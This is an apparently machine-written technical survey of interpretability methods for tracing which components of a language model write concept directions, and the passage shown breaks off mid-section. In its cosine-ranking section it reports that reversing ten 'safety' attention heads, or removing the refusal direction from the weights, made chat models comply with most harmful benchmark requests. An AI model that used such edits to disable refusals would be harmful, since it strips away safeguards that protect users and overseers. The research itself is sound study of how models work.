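# Tracing the components that compute linearly represented concepts in language models

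## Concept directions and the parts of a language model that can write them

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations along which those activations differ depending on whether a concept is present in the text. Researchers have found such directions for sentiment, the truth of a statement, the refusal of a request and whether a name is familiar. Much of that work stops after showing that one can read the concept off the activations, or change the output by adding or removing the vector. A smaller body of research traces these directions back to the parts of the model that produce them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network through the computations of its parts. Anyone who monitors or adjusts a model through a concept direction relies on the parts that produce it, but the direction alone doesn't show which parts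 those are.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and output a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position in the text. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still study closely, each vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. Every layer consists of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

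Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream, and most of the field has followed them. At position $t$, after $L$ layers, it equals

$$x_t^{(L)} = e_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_t^{(l)}$ the output of attention layer $l$ and $m_t^{(l)}$ the output of MLP layer $l$. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score (a logit) for each possible next token.

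Tracing is possible because the stream is a sum of terms added by different parts of the model. Anything computed from the stream by averaging and subtracting is also a sum, so *From Stories to Features* (2026) breaks a concept vector into one term for the embedding and one for each attention and MLP layer. Here, a "component" is any part that adds a term, "writing" means adding it, and "reading" means computing something from the stream. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads it, so a write's effect on later layers also depends on the length of the whole vector.

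Components can only add to the residual stream, so a component can erase information only by adding the negative of the vector that encodes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. A trace therefore has to include components that write opposite to a concept's direction as well as those that write along it.

### What attention heads and MLP neurons add

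Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the gaps with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". The expected next word is something like "great" for the positive reviews and "terrible" for the negative ones. The model makes this prediction at the final "is", a neutral word with the same embedding in both prompts, so any difference between the two residual streams at that position must come from earlier positions.

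Only attention heads can bring it. An attention layer consists of several heads (12 in GPT-2 small) that work in parallel and add their outputs independently. A head at position $t$ assigns a weight $A_{t,s}$ to each position $s$ up to and including its own, and the weights sum to one. It then writes

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, a fixed linear map that converts what the head reads at each position it attends to into what it writes. If a head at "is" gives "incredible" an attention weight of 0.6, it adds 0.6 times the OV matrix applied to the stream at "incredible", plus smaller contributions from other positions. The weights are calculated separately, by comparing a query vector from position $t$ with a key vector from each position $s$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what information it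 moves. A head may always convert positive words into the same vector, yet contribute nothing in a prompt where it attends elsewhere.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each with a fixed input vector $k_i$ and a fixed output vector $v_i$. Leaving out constant terms, the layer writes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The number $\sigma(k_i \cdot x)$ is the neuron's activation. The text can change how far a neuron pushes the stream but never the line along which it pushes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, analysed MLP layers in this form, in which a model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons has 30,000 fixed vectors to write with. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024)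 treats each neuron's term as a separate small update to the stream. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which the activation is a product of two readings of the stream and can be negative, so that a neuron can push along its line in either direction. The output vector is still fixed, and *Weight Patching* (2026) handles heads and single neurons in such models alike, as additive writers to one shared stream.

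### What it means to represent a concept linearly

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation". One can turn a sentence about a man into one about a woman without changing its language, so gender and language are two concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode such concepts as directions, and Park and colleagues found that people use the phrase in three senses:

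- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear function of the activation predicts the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves others alone.

They proved that these senses agree under a suitable definition of angle and length, but only for the representation just before the unembedding. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theory does not cover.

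Some concepts do not fit a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, encode the days of the week as points around a circle. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how one specifies it. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but classifiers trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. They conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location, feature and set of inputs.

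Even within one model, a concept's direction can depend on the layer. A concept usually takes shape over a run of layers, and Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that the layer where a classifier works best shows where the concept is easiest to detect, but not how it formed. In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry compared the directions at the start and end of such a run for 493 concept-model pairs. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.285. A trace therefore tries to explain the direction at one layer, and a trace that starts a few layers later may have to explain a rather different vector.

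### Extracting a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. With the film reviews, one records the stream at the adjective, at a chosen layer, for a set $P$ of positive prompts and a set $N$ of negative ones, and computes

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} x_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} x_n$$

Features that the two sets share, such as the grammar of the template and the topic of films, cancel out. The method depends on well-matched prompts because every systematic difference between the sets remains in $d$, whether or not it is the intended concept. Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat d$. The dot product $\hat d \cdot x$, called the projection, measures how far an activation $x$ lies along the direction.

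A probe learns the direction by training a classifier, such as logistic regression, which fits a weight vector $w$ so that $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$ is near 1 for positive prompts and near 0 for negative ones. The direction is $w$ scaled to unit length. Principal component analysis uses no labels. It returns the direction along which the activations vary most, which is the concept only when the concept is the largest source of variation. For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that when activations were taken at the last word of true and false statements, the leading components sometimes only grouped statements that ended in the same word, such as "China". Activations at the closing full stop worked better.

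On easy data, the methods find nearly the same direction. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the difference in means and the logistic-regression direction, and 0.95 between the difference in means and the first principal component. A random direction had a similarity of about 0.01 with each.

The difference in means and the direction found by a logistic regression probe can also differ when a second feature overlaps with the concept, as Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose, in two dimensions, that truth moves an activation to $(1, 0)$ and falsehood moves it to $(-1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature then shifts it along $(0.6, 0.8)$ by some amount between −1 and 1. The unrelated shifts average out, so the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$, exactly the truth direction. On cleanly separable data, logistic regression converges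 to the boundary with the widest margin. Its weights point along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature and has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the truth direction. The probe detects truth more consistently because it gives every true statement the same score, but the difference in means more accurately represents how the residual stream changes when a statement goes from false to true.

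Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the distinction in general terms in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A difference in means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, whereas a probe's weights define a function that assigns a number to each point. If one re-describes the space through an invertible matrix $M$, the displacement $v$ becomes $Mv$ but the weights $w$ become $M^{-\top}w$, so comparing the two by their cosine assumes a fixed notion of angle. Principal components need that assumption too, because they rank directions by variance. The difference in means has a clear advantage for studying what writes a direction, because it is a difference of activations and therefore a sum of component outputs. Marks and Tegmark also found that it had more causal effect on the model's answers than the directions from other probes.

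### Sparse features

Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. This is usually attributed to superposition. A stream of 768 numbers has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and models appear to use these extra directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this a working hypothesis that may turn out to be false. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that try to recover the directions a model uses. They rebuild an activation as $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, a constant plus a few vectors $d_i$ from a long learned list, with most of the strengths $f_i$ at zero. Each vector in the list is called a sparse feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders, which compute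 the same kind of sum but rebuild an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's features therefore approximate steps in the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features only describe what the stream contains at one point. Both methods are approximate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and its reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations. Beckmann and Queloz add that some features may be statistical artefacts of the training method.

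### Writers, triggers and readers

A successful probe shows little more than that a concept can be read from the activations at some layer, and it may succeed merely by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even a sound probe doesn't show which components put the concept there, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They give the example of a report that quotes a toxic remark and continues with the harmless word "removed". An explanation of why the model predicts "removed" need not explain how the toxicity came to be represented in the residual stream.

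A probe can read a concept from a direction without the model using that direction. Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random features. The gap was much narrower, 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Alignment with a probe is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

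Three questions about a concept direction are easy to run together:

- What writes it? The answer is a list of components whose outputs lie along the direction, with an amount for each. In the film review, one candidate is a head that attends from "is" to "incredible" and adds positive sentiment at "is".
- What triggers the writers? A neuron writes only when its input vector matches something in the stream, and that something can be quite unlike what it writes. A neuron that adds negative sentiment might respond to the word "horrible", or to a "not" that a head has carried over from earlier in the sentence.
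- What reads it? These are the later components that take the direction as input, and through them the unembedding, which has to turn positive sentiment into a higher logit for "great".

Evidence about which components read a concept direction is often confused with evidence about which components write it. Adding a vector to the stream and watching the output change tests the readers. It doesn't show which components normally write the direction, because the experimenter added the vector. Conversely, a list of writers can be complete even if nothing downstream uses what they write. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between the formation of a representation, which involves writers and triggers, and its use, which involves readers.

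Researchers mainly try to identify which attention heads, MLP neurons or sparse features write a given direction, and how much of it they account for together. Where the methods allow, they also study the triggers. A direction might depend on a few strong components, or it might be diffuse, the total of many small contributions. Direct attribution, which projects each component's output onto the direction, gives a first estimate. Ablation removes a component's output, and activation patching replaces it with the output from another prompt. Both test whether the direction depends on that component.

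## Measuring how much each component writes along a direction

### Splitting a projection into parts

The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so its projection onto a unit concept direction $\hat d$ splits in the same way:

$$\hat d\cdot x_t^{(L)}=\hat d\cdot e_t+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\hat d\cdot a_t^{(l)}+\hat d\cdot m_t^{(l)}\right)$$

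Each term on the right is one component's direct attribution. It is positive when the component writes along the direction and negative when it writes against it. The terms add up exactly to the projection on the left, and they can all be computed from a single run of the model.

Researchers first used this arithmetic to explain logits. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and apart from a normalisation step, a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. Direct logit attribution splits that dot product into one term per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call each term the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has through later components. Replacing the token's row with $\hat d$ gives the component's direct effect on a concept.

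An attention layer's term splits further, over its heads and over the tokens each head attends to:

$$\hat d\cdot h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,(r\cdot x_s),\qquad r=(W_OW_V)^{\top}\hat d$$

Here $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$ after normalisation. The vector $r$ is the direction that the head's OV matrix converts into writing along $\hat d$, and it usually differs from $\hat d$. Suppose a head writes 2.0 along $\hat d$ on positive film reviews and 0.2 on negative ones. It may attend to the adjective with a weight of 0.5 in both kinds of review, but read 4.0 along $r$ in positive reviews and 0.4 in negative ones. Or it may read 4.0 in both, but attend with a weight of 0.5 in positive reviews and 0.05 in negative ones. The direct attribution is the same whether the difference comes from what the head reads or from how strongly it attends.

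For an MLP layer the formula is

$$\hat d\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot\hat d)$$

A neuron's direct attribution is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the direction. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.2 writes 0.6 along the direction. Studies of toxicity and expressed emotion apply this formula to individual neurons, while studies of refusal mostly apply the versions for heads and layers.

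The dot product $v_i\cdot\hat d$ depends only on the weights, so one can compute it for every neuron without running the model on any text, but a large value doesn't show that the neuron matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation and multiplied out its weights to get the direct connection from each input token to each output token. The strongest connection from the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute such connections to the model packing more connections into the residual stream than it has room for. Deleting the 70% of connections that moved the output least raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. Similarly, a neuron's output vector may line up with a concept direction by accident, and the neuron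 may never be active when the concept is present.

A projection also includes whatever a component writes on every prompt, with or without the concept. The contrastive version removes that constant part. If a component $c$ has mean output $\bar c_P$ on prompts with the concept and $\bar c_N$ on prompts without it, its contribution is

$$\Delta_c=\hat d\cdot(\bar c_P-\bar c_N)$$

When $\hat d$ is the difference-in-means direction from the same prompts, position and layer, the contributions add up to the length of the unscaled vector $d$:

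$$\sum_c\Delta_c=\hat d\cdot(\bar x_P-\bar x_N)=\hat d\cdot d=\lVert d\rVert$$

The method divides the length of the concept vector among the components that wrote it. If the direction is a probe's weights instead, the contributions add up to the difference between the two groups' mean projections onto that direction.

The same arithmetic works for learned features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer. Before negative values are set to zero, a feature's strength is the dot product of this concatenated vector with the feature's input weights. Splitting both vectors by head gives each head's contribution, and splitting that contribution further shows which earlier tokens it came from. They call this direct feature attribution.

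### A worked example

The example is a small model with an embedding, two attention heads and two MLP layers. The table gives each component's mean projection onto $\hat d$ on prompts with and without the concept. The shares are rounded.

| Component | With concept | Without concept | Difference | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
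| Head B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 29% |
| MLP 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10% |
| MLP 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −24% |
| Total | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 100% |

The embedding contributes nothing to the gap because it writes 0.1 whether or not the concept is present. MLP 1 writes 0.6 when the concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent, so it contributes only 0.2 to the gap.

Head A's 1.8 is 86% of the gap of 2.1, and head B's share is 29%, so the two heads together account for 114%. The shares can exceed 100% because the gap is what remains after MLP 2 subtracts 0.5. If MLP 2 contributed −1.3 instead, the gap would shrink to 1.3 and head A's share would rise to 138%, even though head A's output had not changed. It is clearer to report the positive and negative contributions separately. Three components write a total of 2.6 along the direction, 69% of it from head A, and MLP 2 writes 0.5 against it.

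The 86% also doesn't determine how much the gap falls when head A's contribution is removed, because the same table is compatible with different results. Suppose we hold head A's projection at 0.2 on every prompt. If the other components write what they wrote before, the gap falls from 2.1 to 0.3, a loss of 86%. But if MLP 2 comes after head A, it may write against the direction only because it reads head A's output. Its −0.5 would then disappear too, and the gap would fall to 0.8, a loss of 62%.

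### The number of components in a real model

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) splits Llama-2-7B-chat into 1,057 components: one embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP layers. Fewer components can write along a direction at a middle layer. After layer 16, for example, the residual stream at one position is the sum of 529 outputs. Counting MLP neurons separately adds more than 350,000 components, since each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons.

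Wang and colleagues traced a behaviour rather than a concept direction. They asked the model to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding it to use one word. The forbidden word was the right answer in half the prompts and an irrelevant word in the other half. To measure a component's importance, they started with the 1,057 component outputs at the last token of a prompt with an irrelevant forbidden word. They replaced that component's output with its output on the matching prompt that forbade the right answer, left the other 1,056 unchanged, and measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer. Like direct attribution, this counts only what a component adds to the final sum, but it passes the new sum through the real normalisation and unembedding.

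Replacing the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the right answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. In the 13B and 70B versions of the model, this took 36 and 34 components. The behaviour therefore looks concentrated in about 3% of the components. However, some heads raise the logit of the forbidden word, so the effect of replacing everything is a net total, like the 2.1 in the worked example. The 35 components were also quite unlike one another. The most important head put on average 57% of its attention on the forbidden word, and another of the 35 put 0.04% on it.

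### Ranking heads by cosine similarity

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, propose a general recipe for finding the attention heads associated with any concept. They represent the concept as a vector $v$, which may be a difference in means, a sparse autoencoder's feature or a row of the unembedding matrix. They then run the model on a set $P$ of prompts that express the concept and score each head $h$ by its average cosine similarity to the vector:

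$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{v\cdot h(p)}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h(p)\rVert}$$

The highest-scoring heads form the concept's "module". Su and colleagues chose the module's size by looking for a break in the sorted scores, which gave 3 to 10 heads for every concept they tried. To test a module, they multiplied the outputs of its heads by a single number. A factor above 1 amplifies what the heads write, and a negative factor reverses it.

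| Concept | Model | Heads | Factor | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5 | −1 | French replies to French questions | 85.35% | 1.66% |
| Reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 | 1.4 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.61% | 85.44% |
| Reasoning | Gemma-7B base | 5 | 1.2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.36% | 56.71% |
| Safety | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 | −1.7 | Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 71.1% |
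| Safety | Qwen-7B-chat | 10 | −0.7 | Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 7.0% | 78.0% |
| Safety | Gemma-7B-IT | 10 | −0.8 | Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 8.2% | 84.3% |

The effects on French and safety are large. Intervening on five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, all in the second half of the network, switched nearly all its French replies to English. On Llama-2-7B-chat, editing the weights so that no component can write along the refusal direction produced compliance with 22.6% of harmful requests, and reversing ten heads worked much better. On Qwen-7B-chat the two methods were about equal. The reasoning results are weak. Su and colleagues chose the factors by searching over possible values, and the gain for Llama was 0.8 points. The same intervention lowered that model's score on one coding benchmark by 1.8 points, which they describe as no major degradation.

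They also compared the modules of Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning. Across four concepts, only one head differed. They take this as evidence that the base model had already learned these concepts.

The cosine score has several weaknesses as a way to find the components that write along a direction. It leaves out the length of a head's output. A head with an output of length 0.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 writes 0.18 along the direction, while a head with an output of length 10 and a similarity of 0.2 writes 2.0, yet the first ranks far higher. The score also uses only prompts that express the concept, so a head that writes along the vector on every prompt, as MLP 1 mostly does in the worked example, scores as well as one that responds to the concept. The reasoning vector had no contrasting set. It was the average activation on 100 mathematics problems, so it contained whatever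 those problems had in common. The ranking also excludes MLP layers. If the vector comes from a middle layer, heads in later layers can rank highly even though they wrote none of it.

The interventions don't remove these doubts, because they scale a head's whole output, including the parts unrelated to the concept. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish causes and that a module may contain too many or too few heads.

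### Effects through later layers

Direct attribution covers only one step, from a component's output to the sum, so it misses heads that matter a lot without writing anything along the direction. For example, if a head only moves information about the word "not" to where it triggers a sentiment neuron, direct attribution attributes the whole effect to the neuron.

The opposite error occurs when later components cancel what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ at later points, using the ratio

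$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer and then dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 90% of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the early head's output from the third layer's heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

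This produces misleading attributions. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution credited the early head with raising the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's attributed contribution was no smaller when its input was unrelated text, so the contribution did not depend on the prompt. The contrastive version would help somewhat here, because a contribution that is the same on every prompt cancels out in the difference. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching.

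Contributions can also cancel because of something irrelevant to the concept, such as a token's position in the text. The Anthropic model had a feature that was active on line breaks, and its strongest positive connections came from position. Position information reached the feature both directly and through an attention head. These two contributions were strongly anti-correlated and added up to a roughly constant number. If concept and non-concept prompts differ in length, a pair like this can show up as two large contributions with opposite signs.

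Even a correctly measured direct effect can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads in several model families with the same heads' outputs on unrelated text. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. They found it in many late-layer heads, but the amount varied a great deal from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

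### Layer normalisation

The sum over components is exact for the residual stream, but because of layer normalisation, later layers receive the stream divided by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream has a projection of 3 on the concept direction and a length of 50. A later layer receives a projection of roughly 0.06, up to a constant. If a component adds a vector perpendicular to the direction and lengthens the stream to 60, the later layer receives 0.05. The component's direct attribution is zero, even though it has reduced the projection that all later layers receive.

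Direct logit attribution usually treats the divisor in the last normalisation as fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes. For each head in GPT-2 small, they compared the attributed effect on the correct next token with the real effect of subtracting the head's output before the last normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the real effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its normalisation layers one at a time with fixed scaling. The resulting model had zero attribution error but a slightly higher loss.

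An error of that size doesn't necessarily change the order of the components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made a similar comparison for the neurons and layers involved in one numerical task, and found that scores computed without the normalisation differed from directly measured effects only in magnitude. Direct attribution therefore seems safer for ranking components than for stating how much each one contributes, although a single task isn't enough to establish this.

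Normalisation also explains part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda observed. If a head in the last layer has no later components to compensate for it, replacing its output changes the logit by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the replacement and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 that drops to zero, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$ instead of −0.5, because a shorter stream makes everything else in it count for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured.

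### Directions that change between layers

The formulas project every component onto the direction at one chosen layer, even when the component sits many layers earlier. Since a concept's direction can turn considerably between layers, the choice of layer can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose the direction is $(1, 0)$ at an early layer and $(0.285, 0.959)$ at a later one. Their cosine similarity is 0.285, the average Henry measured between the start and end of a concept's formation. An MLP layer that writes $(-1, 1)$ contributes −1 along the early direction and about +0.67 along the later one.

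*From Stories to Features* extracts a separate vector for each concept at every layer, so one could also project each component's output onto its own layer's direction. But the contributions would no longer add up to the length of any one vector.

### Components that copy

When a head moves a concept from one token to another, the write at the new position is attributed entirely to that head, even if an earlier component computed the concept. In the film review, suppose head A writes its 1.8 at the final "is" by attending to the adjective with a weight of 0.5. The stream at the adjective then differs by 3.6 along $r$ between positive and negative reviews. If the adjective's embedding supplies 0.6 of that and an MLP layer at the adjective supplies 3.0, then 1.5 of head A's 1.8 came from the MLP layer. The table omits this MLP output because the layer produced it at another position. The output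 may not lie along $\hat d$, since head A reads along $r$.

We can repeat the calculation at the earlier position, with $r$ in place of $\hat d$. Kissane and colleagues do this for attention features in GPT-2 small, holding the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed so that each step stays linear. Their tool traces contributions back through attention layers but not through MLP layers, because MLP neurons respond to the total of their inputs rather than to each part separately.

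*DePass* (Hong, Jiang et al., 2025) extends the idea to MLP layers. It divides the residual stream into parts, for example one for each input token, and carries each part forward through the model with attention weights and neuron activations held at their original values. It splits each neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over how much each part contributed to the neuron's input. If one of two parts contributed 2 and the other 0, the first gets 88% of the neuron's output and the second gets 12%, even though the second had no influence on the neuron. The parts always add up to the true stream, but a different rule for splitting the neurons' outputs would give different shares.

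Hong and colleagues tested DePass on a direction from a truth probe. They gave six models questions with misleading information, used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to the "untruthful" end of the direction, and hid those tokens from the model. On one set of factual questions, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 10% to 43%, compared with 58% without misleading information. An older method, which hides the tokens whose own activations the probe scores as untruthful, reached 26%. DePass did better than the older method in 10 of 12 comparisons across the six models and two datasets. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

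## Following a direction further back with patching, gradients and attribution graphs

Direct attribution identifies the components that write along a concept direction at one layer and position. It doesn't show what those components respond to, and the earlier components they depend on often write along different directions. To trace the computation further back, researchers change earlier activations and measure how the projection onto the direction changes, map the direction back through a head's weights, differentiate the projection, or build a graph of sparse features that ends at a probe's score.

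### Patching with the projection as the measure

In activation patching, the experimenter saves a component's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model runs on another. Most studies then measure a change in the model's output, such as the difference between two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that an internal quantity can serve instead, including the projection onto a probe. Let $P$ be the projection at the chosen layer and position, and call the prompt with the concept "clean" and the one without it "corrupted". Inserting a component's clean output into the corrupted run restores this fraction of the gap:

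$$R(c)=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the projection onto the sentiment direction is 3.2 on a positive film review and 1.1 on a negative one. Inserting head A's output from the positive review into the run on the negative one raises the projection to 2.4, which restores 1.3 of the 2.1 difference, or 62%. The head's direct attribution might be 1.8, or 86%, if a later MLP layer responds by writing 0.5 against the direction. Patching includes such responses. It also detects components that direct attribution misses, such as a head that only carries "not" forward to a sentiment neuron.

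The projection is a good measure because it is continuous and almost linear in what each component adds. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities or accuracy for the same reasons. Recording only whether the probe's classification flipped could make ten components with equal effects all look irrelevant, or make the one that pushed the projection past the threshold look decisive.

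Denoising, which patches clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the projection. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the projection depends on the component. The two can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Restoring the head's clean output isn't enough because the neuron also needs "Peace" as input. The neuron's own clean output already reflects everything before it. A high denoising score may therefore only mean that a component comes after the important steps.

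The pattern reverses when components are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the concept, denoising either one restores the projection, while noising one at a time changes nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes more generally that a set of components that changes behaviour when patched may not be the only one that does, and recommends testing in both directions.

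Patching also finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates the parts that deal with the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country. Ablation needs no second prompt. It replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, so it tests everything the component does, including functions unrelated to the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend paired prompts, mainly because they change some features of the text while holding others fixed. Paired prompts also tend to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does. Ablation can be narrowed to a single direction by subtracting only the part of the output along that direction. For sparse features, Tiwari and colleagues subtract $\sum_i f_i d_i$ over the chosen features and run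 the rest of the model on what remains.

Ordinary patching lets every later component react. Path patching restricts the effect to one route, from a sender to a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small works out who receives an object in a sentence, uses this procedure:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender head's output taken from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let MLP layers and normalisation recompute, and save what the receiver would compute.
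3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to that saved value, and measure the result.

This path patching procedure excludes routes through intermediate heads but includes routes through MLP layers. To trace a concept direction, one can make the residual stream at the chosen layer the receiver and measure its projection onto the direction. Path patching can then distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching: head A may affect the direction only through head B, or head A may write along the direction itself and head B amplify the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalises the technique as a way to state which routes a behaviour depends on.

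### Passing a direction back through an attention head

Patching shows that a head matters but not what it reads. For a single head, the weights supply that answer. Let $W=W_OW_V$ be its OV matrix. The amount the head writes along $\hat d$ per unit of attention is

$$\hat d\cdot(Wx_s)=\hat d^{\top}Wx_s=(W^{\top}\hat d)\cdot x_s$$

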